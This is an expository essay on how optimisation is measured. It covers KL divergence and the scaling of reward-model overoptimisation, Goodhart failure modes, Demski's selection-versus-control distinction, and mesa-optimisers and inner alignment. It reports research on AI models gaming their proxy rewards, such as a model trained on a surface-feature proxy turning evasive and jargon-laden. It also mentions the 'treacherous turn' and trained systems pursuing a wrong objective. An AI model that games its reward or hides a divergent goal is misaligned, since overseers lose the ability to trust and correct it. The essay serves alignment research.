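
### The 2022 experiment

The best-known test of how KL relates to damage is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. This gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

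They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it further so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely.

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Simple curves fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they are:

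- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β how quickly the damage builds up, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so with half the β, engineers can optimise twice as far in d, or four times as far in KL, before going further does harm.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using runs of up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results of a 60,000-draw run, at about 10 nats. β fell smoothly as the proxy models got larger. The size of the model being optimised mattered surprisingly little, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

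These regularities are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge. The best out of 100 was a tornado, with a far higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Few people would agree with that ranking. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not capture the gap between the two.

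### Equal nats, unequal damage

Comparing the two methods gives evidence against KL as a universal unit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues concluded against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation between algorithms. Changes that affect neither score, such as a new preference for semicolons, can add KL, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little.

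In these experiments, adding a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score that the model achieved for a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. The match was still imperfect, since reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and then reached a higher gold peak. If the original model's answers are the baseline and the proxy supplies the ranking, then the number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure depends, for any one question, only on the proxy score achieved. Two methods that reach the same proxy score get the same number of bits, however much KL each has used. The 2022 results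 therefore count against KL more heavily than against bits of rank. In practice, though, a heavily trained model may produce answers that the original would not give in any feasible number of draws, and then nobody can estimate their rank.

There was no special reason to think KL was the right unit. In the LessWrong discussion of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers explained that they had used it mostly because earlier work did. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, suggested that Yudkowsky's definition still basically works as a measure, even though the idea that inspired it, optimisation as random search, does not hold up. Best-of-n sampling is random search, and the single-number measures behave best on it.

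### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A different approach is to ask how a proxy fails before asking how strongly anyone has optimised for it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 2 points above average on the goal. Stronger selection on the proxy therefore still improves the goal on average.

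Extremal failure happens when selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, but a reward model that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Causal failure comes from the intervention itself. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records has not taught them anything, and building enough windmills in one place changes the wind that the plan relied on. In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward.

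Gao and colleagues used this scheme to interpret their curves. Regressional failure with well-behaved noise cannot make the gold score fall, so they attributed most of the fall, and therefore most of β, to extremal failure. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

Under this interpretation, two runs that end at the same distance d can have quite different gold scores, so total KL alone cannot predict the result. Suppose engineers cover the distance in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β·d·ln k higher than with a single stage. Retraining repairs the extremal damage, because the new reward model has been trained on the unusual answers, but it does not change the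 regressional part.

The 2022 experiment did not test this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. Gains on a logarithmic curve shrink in the same way, since going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey's finding matches the curve only in general direction. The boundaries between the kinds are also not firm. In the LessWrong discussion, the same researcher said that pure noise could be separated out cleanly but the rest was "a bit blurry".

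### Selection, control and the chance to start again

David Manheim's series of posts, which includes *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, combined these mechanisms with Demski's distinction between selection and control from *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can usually examine an option without changing anything else, whereas a controller has to enter a state to examine it and may be unable to return. Manheim therefore expected regressional and extremal failures to affect selection most, and causal failures to be more serious in control.

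He used the design and flight of a rocket as his example. A search for the route that uses the least fuel might choose a slingshot around the sun that would expose the crew to lethal heat, because the score included fuel but not heat. The planners can still reject that route, but a rocket already in flight can't start over if its own actions have made its model of the situation wrong. The boundary is not perfect, since enough test launches could fill an orbit with debris and endanger later tests, which is a causal failure within selection.

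A commenter doubted that Goodhart's law applied to controllers. In selection, one can compare the score the process uses with the goal its designers intended. A simple controller may have no explicit score to compare with that goal. The commenter later withdrew part of this objection, and Manheim agreed that the whole scheme was vague.

The 2022 experiment cannot settle whether Manheim was right, because both of its methods count as selection by his criterion. In each, a fixed reward model scored finished answers, and no answer changed the conditions under which the next was scored. The distinction between selection and control therefore does not explain the mismatch in KL between the two methods. The distinction does predict where damage will be hard to undo, which KL in nats does not measure. Testing that prediction would require a system whose actions alter the source of its own reward.

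### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has made it clearer that an imperfect proxy need not do harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as best-of-n sampling draws more answers. Quality may therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call their theorem the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but that name overstates the result, since the theorem allows steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless error, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no damage at any n.

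Even within best-of-n sampling, therefore, engineers can't predict harm from the number of draws alone, because they also have to know which answers the proxy overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall in accuracy as more answers are drawn on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its remedy is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lower the scores of candidates where the prediction fails, since those are probably unlike anything the reward model was trained on. This directly addresses extremal failure, and it changes the harm even when the number of draws stays the same.

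In reinforcement learning, too, researchers can sometimes predict the form of the failure from what the proxy rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment on legal questions with a proxy based on surface features of the answer. The paper proves that if such a proxy has no penalty for declining to commit, an evasive answer is optimal. The trained model did avoid firm conclusions, and it also became wordier and used more citations and jargon. Its proxy score rose without any improvement in correctness. The experiment had only 84 held-out test items, but the researchers could not have predicted evasiveness from the amount of KL divergence.

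In theory, KL is more promising as a shared unit, at least between idealised methods. The ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its proxy score, then rescales. Computing this exactly is impractical for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues showed that a variant of best-of-n sampling, with a random number of draws, comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal at the same average proxy score, if those scores are uniformly distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects ordinary best-of-n sampling with the same ideal in the limit of long outputs. KL may therefore compare the two methods fairly when both behave as the theory describes. Actual reinforcement learning makes many small parameter changes and need not reach the ideal.

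Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to a law that holds across methods. They assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An optimised model whose KL from the original is K can then raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), whatever procedure produced it. The proof shows that the gain cannot exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimising this over t gives the limit. The limit is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. Best-of-16 sampling that used true quality as its score would gain 1.77σ, against a limit of 1.92σ.

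Since a normal distribution is symmetrical, the same argument limits the average loss to σ√(2K) as well. This limit is useful because it applies to every method, but it doesn't predict whether a model will improve or get worse. Of two models at 8 nats, one could be 4σ better than the original and the other 4σ worse. The limit also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, which is least believable for the rare, extremely bad failures that safety theorists fear most.

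Aouad and colleagues also derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on the number of comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, both for best-of-n sampling and for the idealised form of reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They simulated the idealised method by reweighting sampled answers and left tests on trained models to future work. Nobody has yet shown that a given number of nats does the same damage under best-of-n sampling as under reinforcement learning in practice.

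### Limits for one method at a time

Defenders of a single unit can reply that most engineers never need to compare methods, because they choose one and want to know when to stop optimising. The best-of-n curve of 2022 held far beyond the data it was fitted to, and a curve like that lets engineers estimate the peak from runs that use little compute. Khalaf and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the number of draws at which true quality peaks. The search is simple because there is at most one turning point. The data result also gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more optimisation.

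*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that researchers follow KL closely during training, to compare runs and because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. These are good reasons to keep measuring it, but a KL limit found for one optimisation method does not transfer to another. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n sampling needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats, and its quality rises and then falls at a lower KL. Engineers who applied the 10-nat limit to it could therefore pass the peak long before they reached the limit.

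## Selection and control as two kinds of optimisation

KL divergence works badly as a common unit because different training methods use it up at different rates. Abram Demski has a more basic objection to measuring optimisation. Yudkowsky measures it in bits, which express how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. *Selection vs Control* argues that "space of possibilities" means something quite different for a search algorithm than for a guided missile. Demski thinks a better formula might fix the technical problems raised by objections like Armstrong's, but that his own objection calls for splitting the concept into selection, which tries many options and keeps the best, and control, which steers along a single path using feedback.

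### A route planner and a missile

Demski's central case of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. Suppose a courier firm uses it to plan a round of ten deliveries. The algorithm starts with the stops in any order, then repeatedly swaps two of them and calculates the length of the new route. It keeps the new route if that route is shorter, and sometimes keeps a longer one to avoid settling too early on a mediocre route. It keeps longer routes less often as the run goes on, and eventually outputs a single order.

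His main example of control is the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile. Sensors detect the direction of the heat, fins turn the missile towards it, and the cycle repeats until the missile hits or misses.

| | Simulated annealing | Heat-seeking missile |
|---|---|---|
| Options it can try | Any order of stops, and as many orders as time allows | One flight |
| Feedback | The full score of each order it tries | Partial readings on the way, and the full result only at the end |
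| Effect of earlier choices | None on how good any order is | Each turn changes which paths remain open and how good they are |
| What counts | Only the order it finally outputs | Every turn |

The post *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates the contrast with a different way to find the missile's target. A person with a device that could teleport them anywhere in space and back could visit points until they found the target. A wrong guess would waste a little time, whereas a missile that has flown the wrong way may not have enough fuel to turn round.

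Demski doesn't formally define either cluster, selection or control. His most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others. A filter can't optimise much because it runs only once. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

### Bits for a search and bits for a thermostat

Demski considers the calculation of bits fairly objective for a selection process. Ten deliveries can be made in 3,628,800 orders. If the algorithm chooses one and 35 others are at least as short, a random order would do as well one time in 100,800, which gives a score of 16.6 bits. The program already contains the set of options and the rule for scoring them, so anyone can check the result by generating random orders and comparing them with the algorithm's choice.

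Some human choice remains even here, because a neural network's parameters can take any value in a continuous range, and "a random network" is undefined until someone chooses a distribution over those values. But there is an obvious candidate, the distribution used to set the parameters before training.

A controller's score depends far more on the analyst's choice of baseline. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. An analyst who treats all temperatures from 0 to 32 °C as equally likely gives that 1 °C band a baseline probability of 1/32, so the thermostat scores log₂ 32, or 5 bits. A second analyst finds that the room is in the band a quarter of the time with the heating off. Her baseline probability is therefore 1/4, and she gives the same thermostat a score of 2 bits.

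Measuring the unheated room can settle that disagreement, as a comparison room did for the tidying robot, but it doesn't identify the thermostat's target. Demski points out that a controller need not represent its objective anywhere, so an analyst may have to infer it. This thermostat can heat the room but not cool it, so an analyst could reasonably take its target to be any temperature above 19.5 °C. On the uniform baseline, that target has a probability of 12.5/32, and the score falls from 5 bits to 1.4.

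The analyst also has to choose a period. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room in the band for a whole day, and the analyst takes 24 hourly readings. Without heating, each reading would have a 1/4 chance of being in the band. If the unheated readings were independent of each other, the day would score 48 bits. If the unheated room stayed at one temperature all day, the day would score only 2 bits, the same as a single reading. The right figure is between these, because a room that is at 20 °C at noon will probably be near 20 °C at one o'clock. The exact figure depends on the weather and the walls.

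The thermostat's score is still meaningful. Demski thinks selection and control are both meaningful concepts and doesn't want to reserve the word "optimisation" for either. But the route planner's 16.6 bits follow from what is written in its program, while the thermostat's score can't be compared with other scores until someone states the baseline, target and period.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

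Demski was replying to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search. He goes through five cases to show what such a definition leaves out.

A bottle cap has no sensors and no means of acting on sensor readings. It does one job very predictably, and possibly very well. But a commenter noted that a cap pushes back harder as the pressure inside the bottle rises, until the cap breaks, so it is arguably a crude controller.

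A thermostat adds a feedback loop. Real thermostats store the target temperature explicitly, but Demski imagines more complicated systems of the same kind, with many sensors and many ways of responding, in which no single part represents the target.

He gives plants as an example. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, but nobody can point to the part that contains the goal.

A guided missile can have a simple world-model that tracks where the target is. It probably calculates its course from explicit formulae without comparing alternatives, though Demski says he isn't sure about actual missiles. If so, it represents an objective and calculates how to achieve it, but it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

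The chess program adds the search, so it meets their definition. Demski thinks that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before this stage.

The five cases don't form a single scale, because a more capable system can lack a feature that a less capable one has. A plant is much more capable than an ordinary thermostat, but the thermostat stores its target explicitly and the plant doesn't. The missile has a world-model but no search. Demski suggests that somebody could invent a measure of "control power" that would give bottle caps a very low score and systems with complicated feedback loops a high one, whether or not they search, but he doesn't propose a formula.

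The missile is the most important example for safety because it shows that a system can pursue a represented objective competently without searching. Demski thought a trained system might steer powerfully towards the wrong outcome in this way. He expected that it could do severe harm, though not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident.

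One of Hubinger's co-authors replied under *Selection vs Control*, endorsing the distinction and explaining why their paper had concentrated on selection. The argument was that a selector given a very different input will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, since a system might behave coherently in a very wide range of situations without doing any selection. The co-author also wanted a purely behavioural definition, because behaviour does the damage, but the team had not found one.

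Demski answered that missile-like controllers could be simple enough for training to find, and that they would not be stopped by any safeguard that denied a system the computing power to search. The co-author doubted that the design would work for harder tasks. A missile that had to identify a good target for itself and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any explicit search in their design, and the co-author could not say whether their networks had learned to search internally.

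### Selection and control inside one another

A chess program is a controller during a game, since it plays one sequence of moves and can't take any back, but it chooses each move by selection. The two levels need separate scores. The program's score as a selector depends on how good the options it picks are according to its own world-model, while its score as a controller depends on its results in the real game.

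These scores can differ. A courier's route planner may find the shortest of the 3,628,800 orders on its map, scoring the maximum 21.8 bits, and still send the van to a bridge that closed last week. Demski says it annoys him when people mix up selection and control, partly because it looks to him like mistaking a map for the territory.

A search can also produce a controller. Engineers can train a neural network to control a robot by running it many times in simulated physics, which is cheaper than using a real robot. Natural selection produced plants by testing genes in the real world. A reviewer of Demski's post points out that the maker and the product can be of the same type or different types. For example, a person who searches through possible designs can build a thermostat. Reinforcement learning, which the reviewer classes as control, can produce a network that selects. This complicates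 the question of whether a product shares its maker's objective. A controller may have no world-model, in which case it contains nothing that corresponds to the things its maker cares about.

A search can also involve control. Suppose engineers are looking for a good wing shape, and each test takes a day in a wind tunnel. They can't get a wasted day back, so choosing what to test next is a control problem in which the target is to find a good wing quickly. Some search algorithms model how quality varies across the options and use the model to guide the next test. An algorithm can even search that model for the most informative test, which puts a search inside a controller inside a search. Demski notes that designers usually avoid this because of the extra computation, but that it can be worthwhile when each test takes a lot of time or resources.

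The distinction between selection and control helps address Tyler's complaint that Yudkowsky's measure ignores computing resources. If two programs output the same wing, one after trying every shape and the other after twenty well-chosen tests, they get the same number of bits when scored as selectors. But the second controls its own search much better, and that difference needs a separate score.

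### Looking for the dividing line

Demski tried several ways of defining the two clusters, one of which uses the quality of the feedback. Simulated annealing gets the exact length of each route it tries, whereas a missile gets its full result only when it is too late to act on it. If checking an option takes almost no resources, a program can check them all and needs no skill. The more resources each check takes, the more carefully the program has to choose which options to test. When it can't test any, it has to produce one option and try to make it a good one, as a controller does.

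But the accuracy of feedback doesn't separate selection from control. Engineers usually train neural networks on small batches of examples, which give only a noisy estimate of how good the network is. A chess program can't calculate the true value of a move, so it searches through possible replies and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Demski still counts both as selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

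Another possible test is whether earlier choices affect later ones. Simulated annealing counts as selection by this test, even though it considers only small changes to its current route, because all the other routes remain available and as good as they ever were. The counterexample is a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown but fixed payout rates. Pulling a lever doesn't change what any later pull will do. But if one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, twenty pulls on the worse one cost four payouts on average, so the gambler has to consider each pull's likely payout as well as what can be learned from it. Demski calls this control, because every decision counts.

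That led him to compare selection with offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control with online algorithms, where each outcome along the way matters. An engineer can let a network perform terribly for a million training steps if it eventually works, but would not want to train it from scratch on a live website, where customers would see every bad answer. Online algorithms also have to handle an environment that changes as they run.

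Demski thought this the best definition so far, and it explains a confusion in AI research. Researchers originally saw reinforcement learning as a way for an agent to learn while acting, but they often use it offline to train an agent for later use. An algorithm that seems clumsy for one purpose may suit the other, so Demski was less surprised when simpler search methods beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

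Demski's counterexample is natural selection, which he considers obviously a selection process even though it looks more like an online algorithm. A commenter doubted that it was selection at all, because it can only make small modifications to existing organisms. How well an organism does also depends on earlier results, because the other organisms around it form much of its environment. And there is no final output, since what matters is how well the current organisms do. Of the four features in Demski's description of selection, the commenter thought natural selection clearly had only one, direct feedback on each option.

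Demski's remarks on local search answer the point about small modifications, and another commenter granted that nature tests many variants at once and rejects some of them. The other points stand. A similar argument arose in May 2026 in the comments on Douglas's *Optimisation*, about gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks. The algorithm repeatedly makes a small change to the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. A commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates and never accepts or rejects any. The reply was that it can be seen as using the error to choose among all the available small steps. That is a very loose use of "selection", because the algorithm calculates the best direction without trying the alternatives.

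These disputes suggest that the selection and control clusters each have parts that can vary separately. Natural selection tests and rejects many variants, as a search does, but its tests have lasting consequences, as a missile's turns do. Knowing those two facts helps more in predicting what it will do than classifying it as selection or control.

### Whether search is for unsolved problems

In the account based on how difficult feedback is to obtain, control is the fallback when search is impractical. A commenter with experience of control engineering thought Demski had this backwards, and argued that people resort to search when they can't solve the control problem.

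His example was a hot tub at 60 °F that the owner wants at 102 °F. Trying many sequences of switching the heater on and off would find nothing better than leaving it on while the water is too cold and off while it is too hot. Guiding a missile involves momentum, noisy sensors and moving targets, but the principle is the same. The guidance system estimates where the missile is relative to its intended path and steers towards that path. Once engineers know the best action in every situation, they don't need to search for it.

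Demski gave chess as a counterexample. Its rules are completely known, nothing is random and no information is hidden, yet search works better there than almost anywhere. The engineer responded by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He said that a controller can be uncertain about the state of the world, in which case standard mathematics will give it the best estimate, whereas searching through simulated outcomes deals with uncertainty about how to do the mathematics. He compared search to finding the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips, and the standard mathematics to finding it exactly with a formula.

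This refined version is persuasive, and chess fits it, since a player can know every rule without having a formula for the best move. In the same reply, Demski had pointed out that designers put a search inside a controller when they have no direct rule, and a controller inside a search when blind trial becomes too slow. The engineer had recently spent two minutes trying different settings to fix a motor that kept overshooting, because the mathematics would have been tedious and he would probably have made a mistake.

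David Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019), part of his series on optimisation, treats selection and control as the ends of a rough continuum and adds another extreme case, direct solution. For example, a program can use algebra to find the lowest point of a simple curve without trying any options or steering. The same method could run a thermostat or replace a search, so a system's success doesn't show how much searching it does.

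### Two ways of analysing one system

Demski also considered whether selection describes what happens inside a system and control describes its effects from outside. When we call a system a selection process, we mean that it has a set of options, tries them and evaluates them, but when we call it a controller, we mean that it is effective and say very little about how it works.

But people can analyse either kind of system as selection or as control. An engineer who asks how a trained network will perform on new examples is judging the whole learning algorithm like a controller, as something that gets one chance to produce a good network. Decision theorists do the reverse when they describe a controller in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, even if it has no parts that correspond to them. This turns the control problem into a choice among options, which they can solve mathematically.

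Demski therefore suggested that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. One analysis is usually more useful than the other for a bottle cap or a simulated annealing program, but understanding a chess program requires both. Hubinger's co-author agreed, and thought the two analyses roughly matched their own distinction between the objective a system represents internally and the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Demski ended by saying he was probably still somewhat confused about the whole issue.

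This suggestion narrows the gap between the two approaches to optimisation. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, in Yudkowsky's wording of May 2026, calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process". If Demski is right, there are at least two such viewpoints, and an analyst who measures a chess program's optimisation in bits has to say which viewpoint the measurement assumes.

A reviewer with a background in numerical optimisation and control doubted that the post's distinction helps with prediction. A robot built on one mental strategy can emulate one built on another. Trained networks consist of simple units that can together approximate almost any function, so knowing that a network selects or controls may rule out very little about its behaviour. The reviewer still thought the distinction useful for widening expectations, because people who think only about selection will overlook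 some possible systems.

The criticism is largely fair to the 2019 post, which predicts little. The co-author's claim about selectors in unfamiliar situations would be a constraint if true, but the co-author doubted it. However, emulation takes resources, and the reviewer acknowledged that designs differ in efficiency because they make different behaviours simple. A network with limited size and time may therefore be unable to imitate every strategy, which would allow weak predictions about which behaviours are likely.

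### Searching a map and searching the territory

John Wentworth drew the distinction differently in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), based on whether the options are in a model, which he calls the map, or in the world, the territory. A route planner or a person making a plan works on the map, while a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile or water flowing downhill works directly on the territory.

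He illustrates this with someone searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can use a balance scale to check the rocks one at a time, discarding any that are heavier than the reference and comparing each of the others with the best so far, keeping the heavier. Alternatively, they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and apply the same procedure to the list. They then still have to find the actual rock, which may be hard if the rocks aren't labelled. Both methods use the same algorithm, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

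The map's advantage is that people can start building it before they know the task, and can then use it for many tasks. Commenters pointed out that making a map of 1,000 rocks with only a balance scale takes roughly 10,000 weighings, because sorting the rocks is enough. Wentworth had assumed it would mean comparing every pair, which takes 499,500. Once the rocks are sorted, any new reference weight needs about ten weighings, because each one halves the part of the list that remains. Searching the unsorted pile takes up to 1,999 weighings for each reference weight. If every search took that many, sorting first would take fewer weighings in total from the sixth reference weight onward.

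The map also adds sources of error, since the scale may drift during measurement or the spreadsheet may contain mistakes. A commenter added that the map's makers have to guess what will matter. A list of weights is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock. Searching the territory needs only a working balance. For similar reasons, many feedback controllers work well even when the engineer's model of the system is slightly wrong.

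Wentworth's distinction groups natural selection with the thermostat, because natural selection has no model and tests real organisms. The distinction also weakens Demski's claim that selection has an objective space of possibilities, since in Wentworth's view unrealised alternatives exist only in a model. Biologists can describe the space of all possible DNA sequences, but evolution has sampled only a tiny part of it. The courier's 3,628,800 possible orderings are objective in the sense that everybody agrees on them, because the program's model defines them.

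Some readers doubted that selection and control were sharply distinct. A spreadsheet is a physical object, so searching it is also a process in the world. One commenter thought the difference was a matter of degree, and another described a missile that uses satellite navigation to reach the right area and then its own sensors to find the target. A person looking for an ice cream stand in a park may likewise keep checking both their phone and their surroundings. Even a thermostat could be said to use a very simple map, with one entry for "too cold" and another for "warm enough", which is why the same device could control the water level in a tank.

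These examples show that systems mix selection and control, but the two still differ in practice. When the courier's van reaches the closed bridge, the stored map is wrong, and searching it for longer won't reveal the error. A driver who looks at the road will notice the closure but can't inspect ten other routes at once. To predict how a system will fail, an engineer needs to know which parts of its work depend on stored information and which on fresh observation.

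### Goals as targets to steer towards

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Ngo applies Demski's distinction to goals. He proposes describing an intelligent agent's goals with a goal-model instead of a utility function. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't really know what a world-model is.

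A utility function usually scores states of the world on fairly simple features, such as how much of various goods people consume. This suits selection, which needs to score whatever options come up. Ngo thinks a utility function is a poor description of an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. The architect has a detailed sense of how the parts should fit together and can keep moving closer to that ideal, but might be unable to score every inferior cathedral, or to say what chance of one building would be worth a given chance of another. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

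The measures of optimisation based on utility require a number for each outcome, and the six conditions of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel require the agent to rank every gamble. If Ngo is right about the architect, those numbers may not exist, and an analyst who supplies them is adding something to the agent's goal. Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires only an ordering of outcomes, though the architect may not have even that for buildings far from the ideal.

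A commenter gave the decision transformer as a working example of behaviour without a utility function. Researchers can train a network to predict what happens in recorded video games, then have it generate actions on the assumption that the player wins. The system plays reasonably well although nothing in it assigns a value to outcomes. It doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the win, because it predicts what a winning player would probably do, and it can choose actions that accompany winning without causing it.

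Ngo thinks steering best describes an agent that is already close to its goal. A chief executive can steer a company on a steady upward course, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer, and first has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. A dancer steers during a performance, but had to choose the piece beforehand and the career before that. This suggests that selection is an outer loop that sets the target, and control is an inner loop that pursues it.

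A commenter objected that choosing a career is still control by Demski's standard, because the student gets to live only one of the possible careers. By contrast, a dancer would be doing real selection if they learned half a dozen dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the coach's favourite. The dancer would then have to predict only whether the competition judges shared the coach's taste. Someone who chooses a dance before learning any also has to predict their own future skill. On this account, selection and control differ in how much an agent has to predict without being able to test it.

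The objection is right about Demski's terms, though the student can still be selecting among imagined careers, as a chess program selects among imagined moves. Ngo then questions the order of the loops. People need some criterion for choosing between plans, and he suggests that it comes from their identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They adjust their lives to keep these descriptions true and ignore evidence against them, so the outermost loop may be control. Another commenter asked what makes people prefer one identity to another. The reply was that new identities have to fit older ones, and that the chain goes back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past.

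## Searching while running, or shaped by earlier training

Several theorists distinguish optimisation that happens while a system runs from optimisation that happened earlier, when something else was shaping the system. Two drivers who both stop in the right place at a yellow light can differ in a similar way. A learner may have to work out whether there is room to stop, while an experienced driver brakes without thinking, out of a habit shaped by years of practice.

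### The definition based on search

Hubinger and colleagues have the strictest rule. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results aren't enough, so applying the rule requires knowing which algorithm the system runs.

Learning algorithms count as optimisers, so a mesa-optimiser is always the product of another optimiser, which the paper calls the base optimiser. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not a small agent hidden inside it.

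Each optimiser has its own objective. The base objective is the one training uses to score networks, such as "reach a door" in the maze example. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses to score its own options, which might be "reach something red". A third, the behavioural objective, is what an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions.

Engineers therefore have two problems. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that matches what they want, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. If they solve only the outer problem, they may get a network that scores well throughout training and pursues a different objective afterwards.

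The paper's focus on search rests partly on an argument by its co-author Vladimir Mikulik. In a reply to *Selection vs Control*, he tentatively argued that a searcher should keep pursuing its objective on unfamiliar inputs, while a controller may just stop working.

### Pursuing a goal without searching

Demski's objection starts from the vagueness of the word "search". His later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum that begins with a program that tries every possibility. It continues through searches guided by rules of thumb, efficient methods that home in on an answer, and direct calculation, and ends with a table of stored answers.

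A pricing problem shows how gradual the change is. A shop pays £20 for each lamp, and at a price of p pounds it sells 100 − p lamps a week, so its weekly profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). One program calculates the profit at every whole-pound price from £0 to £100 and keeps the best of the 101. Another checks whether profit is rising or falling in the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the peak, and repeats, which takes about seven checks. A third uses algebra to find the best price, which is halfway between the shop's cost and the price at which nobody buys. A fourth has stored the answer. All four set the price at £60.

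If the shop's cost rises to £30, the best price becomes £65. The first three programs find this price once somebody enters the new cost, while the fourth still gives £60. The algebraic program adapts as well as the exhaustive one, although it doesn't search. It would fail if sales didn't fall in a straight line as the price rose, because its formula assumes they do. But the halving method can also fail, by settling on the lower of two peaks. Mikulik's argument therefore seems right about stored answers but wrong about some of the methods between stored answers and search.

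Demski suggested that safety theorists not try to draw a line on this continuum. In his terms, a mesa-searcher is a trained system that runs an internal optimisation algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, including one that works like a thermostat or has memorised actions that succeed. Every mesa-searcher is also a mesa-controller. Demski considers two systems equally worrying if they are equally effective at pursuing the wrong objective, whatever algorithms they run.

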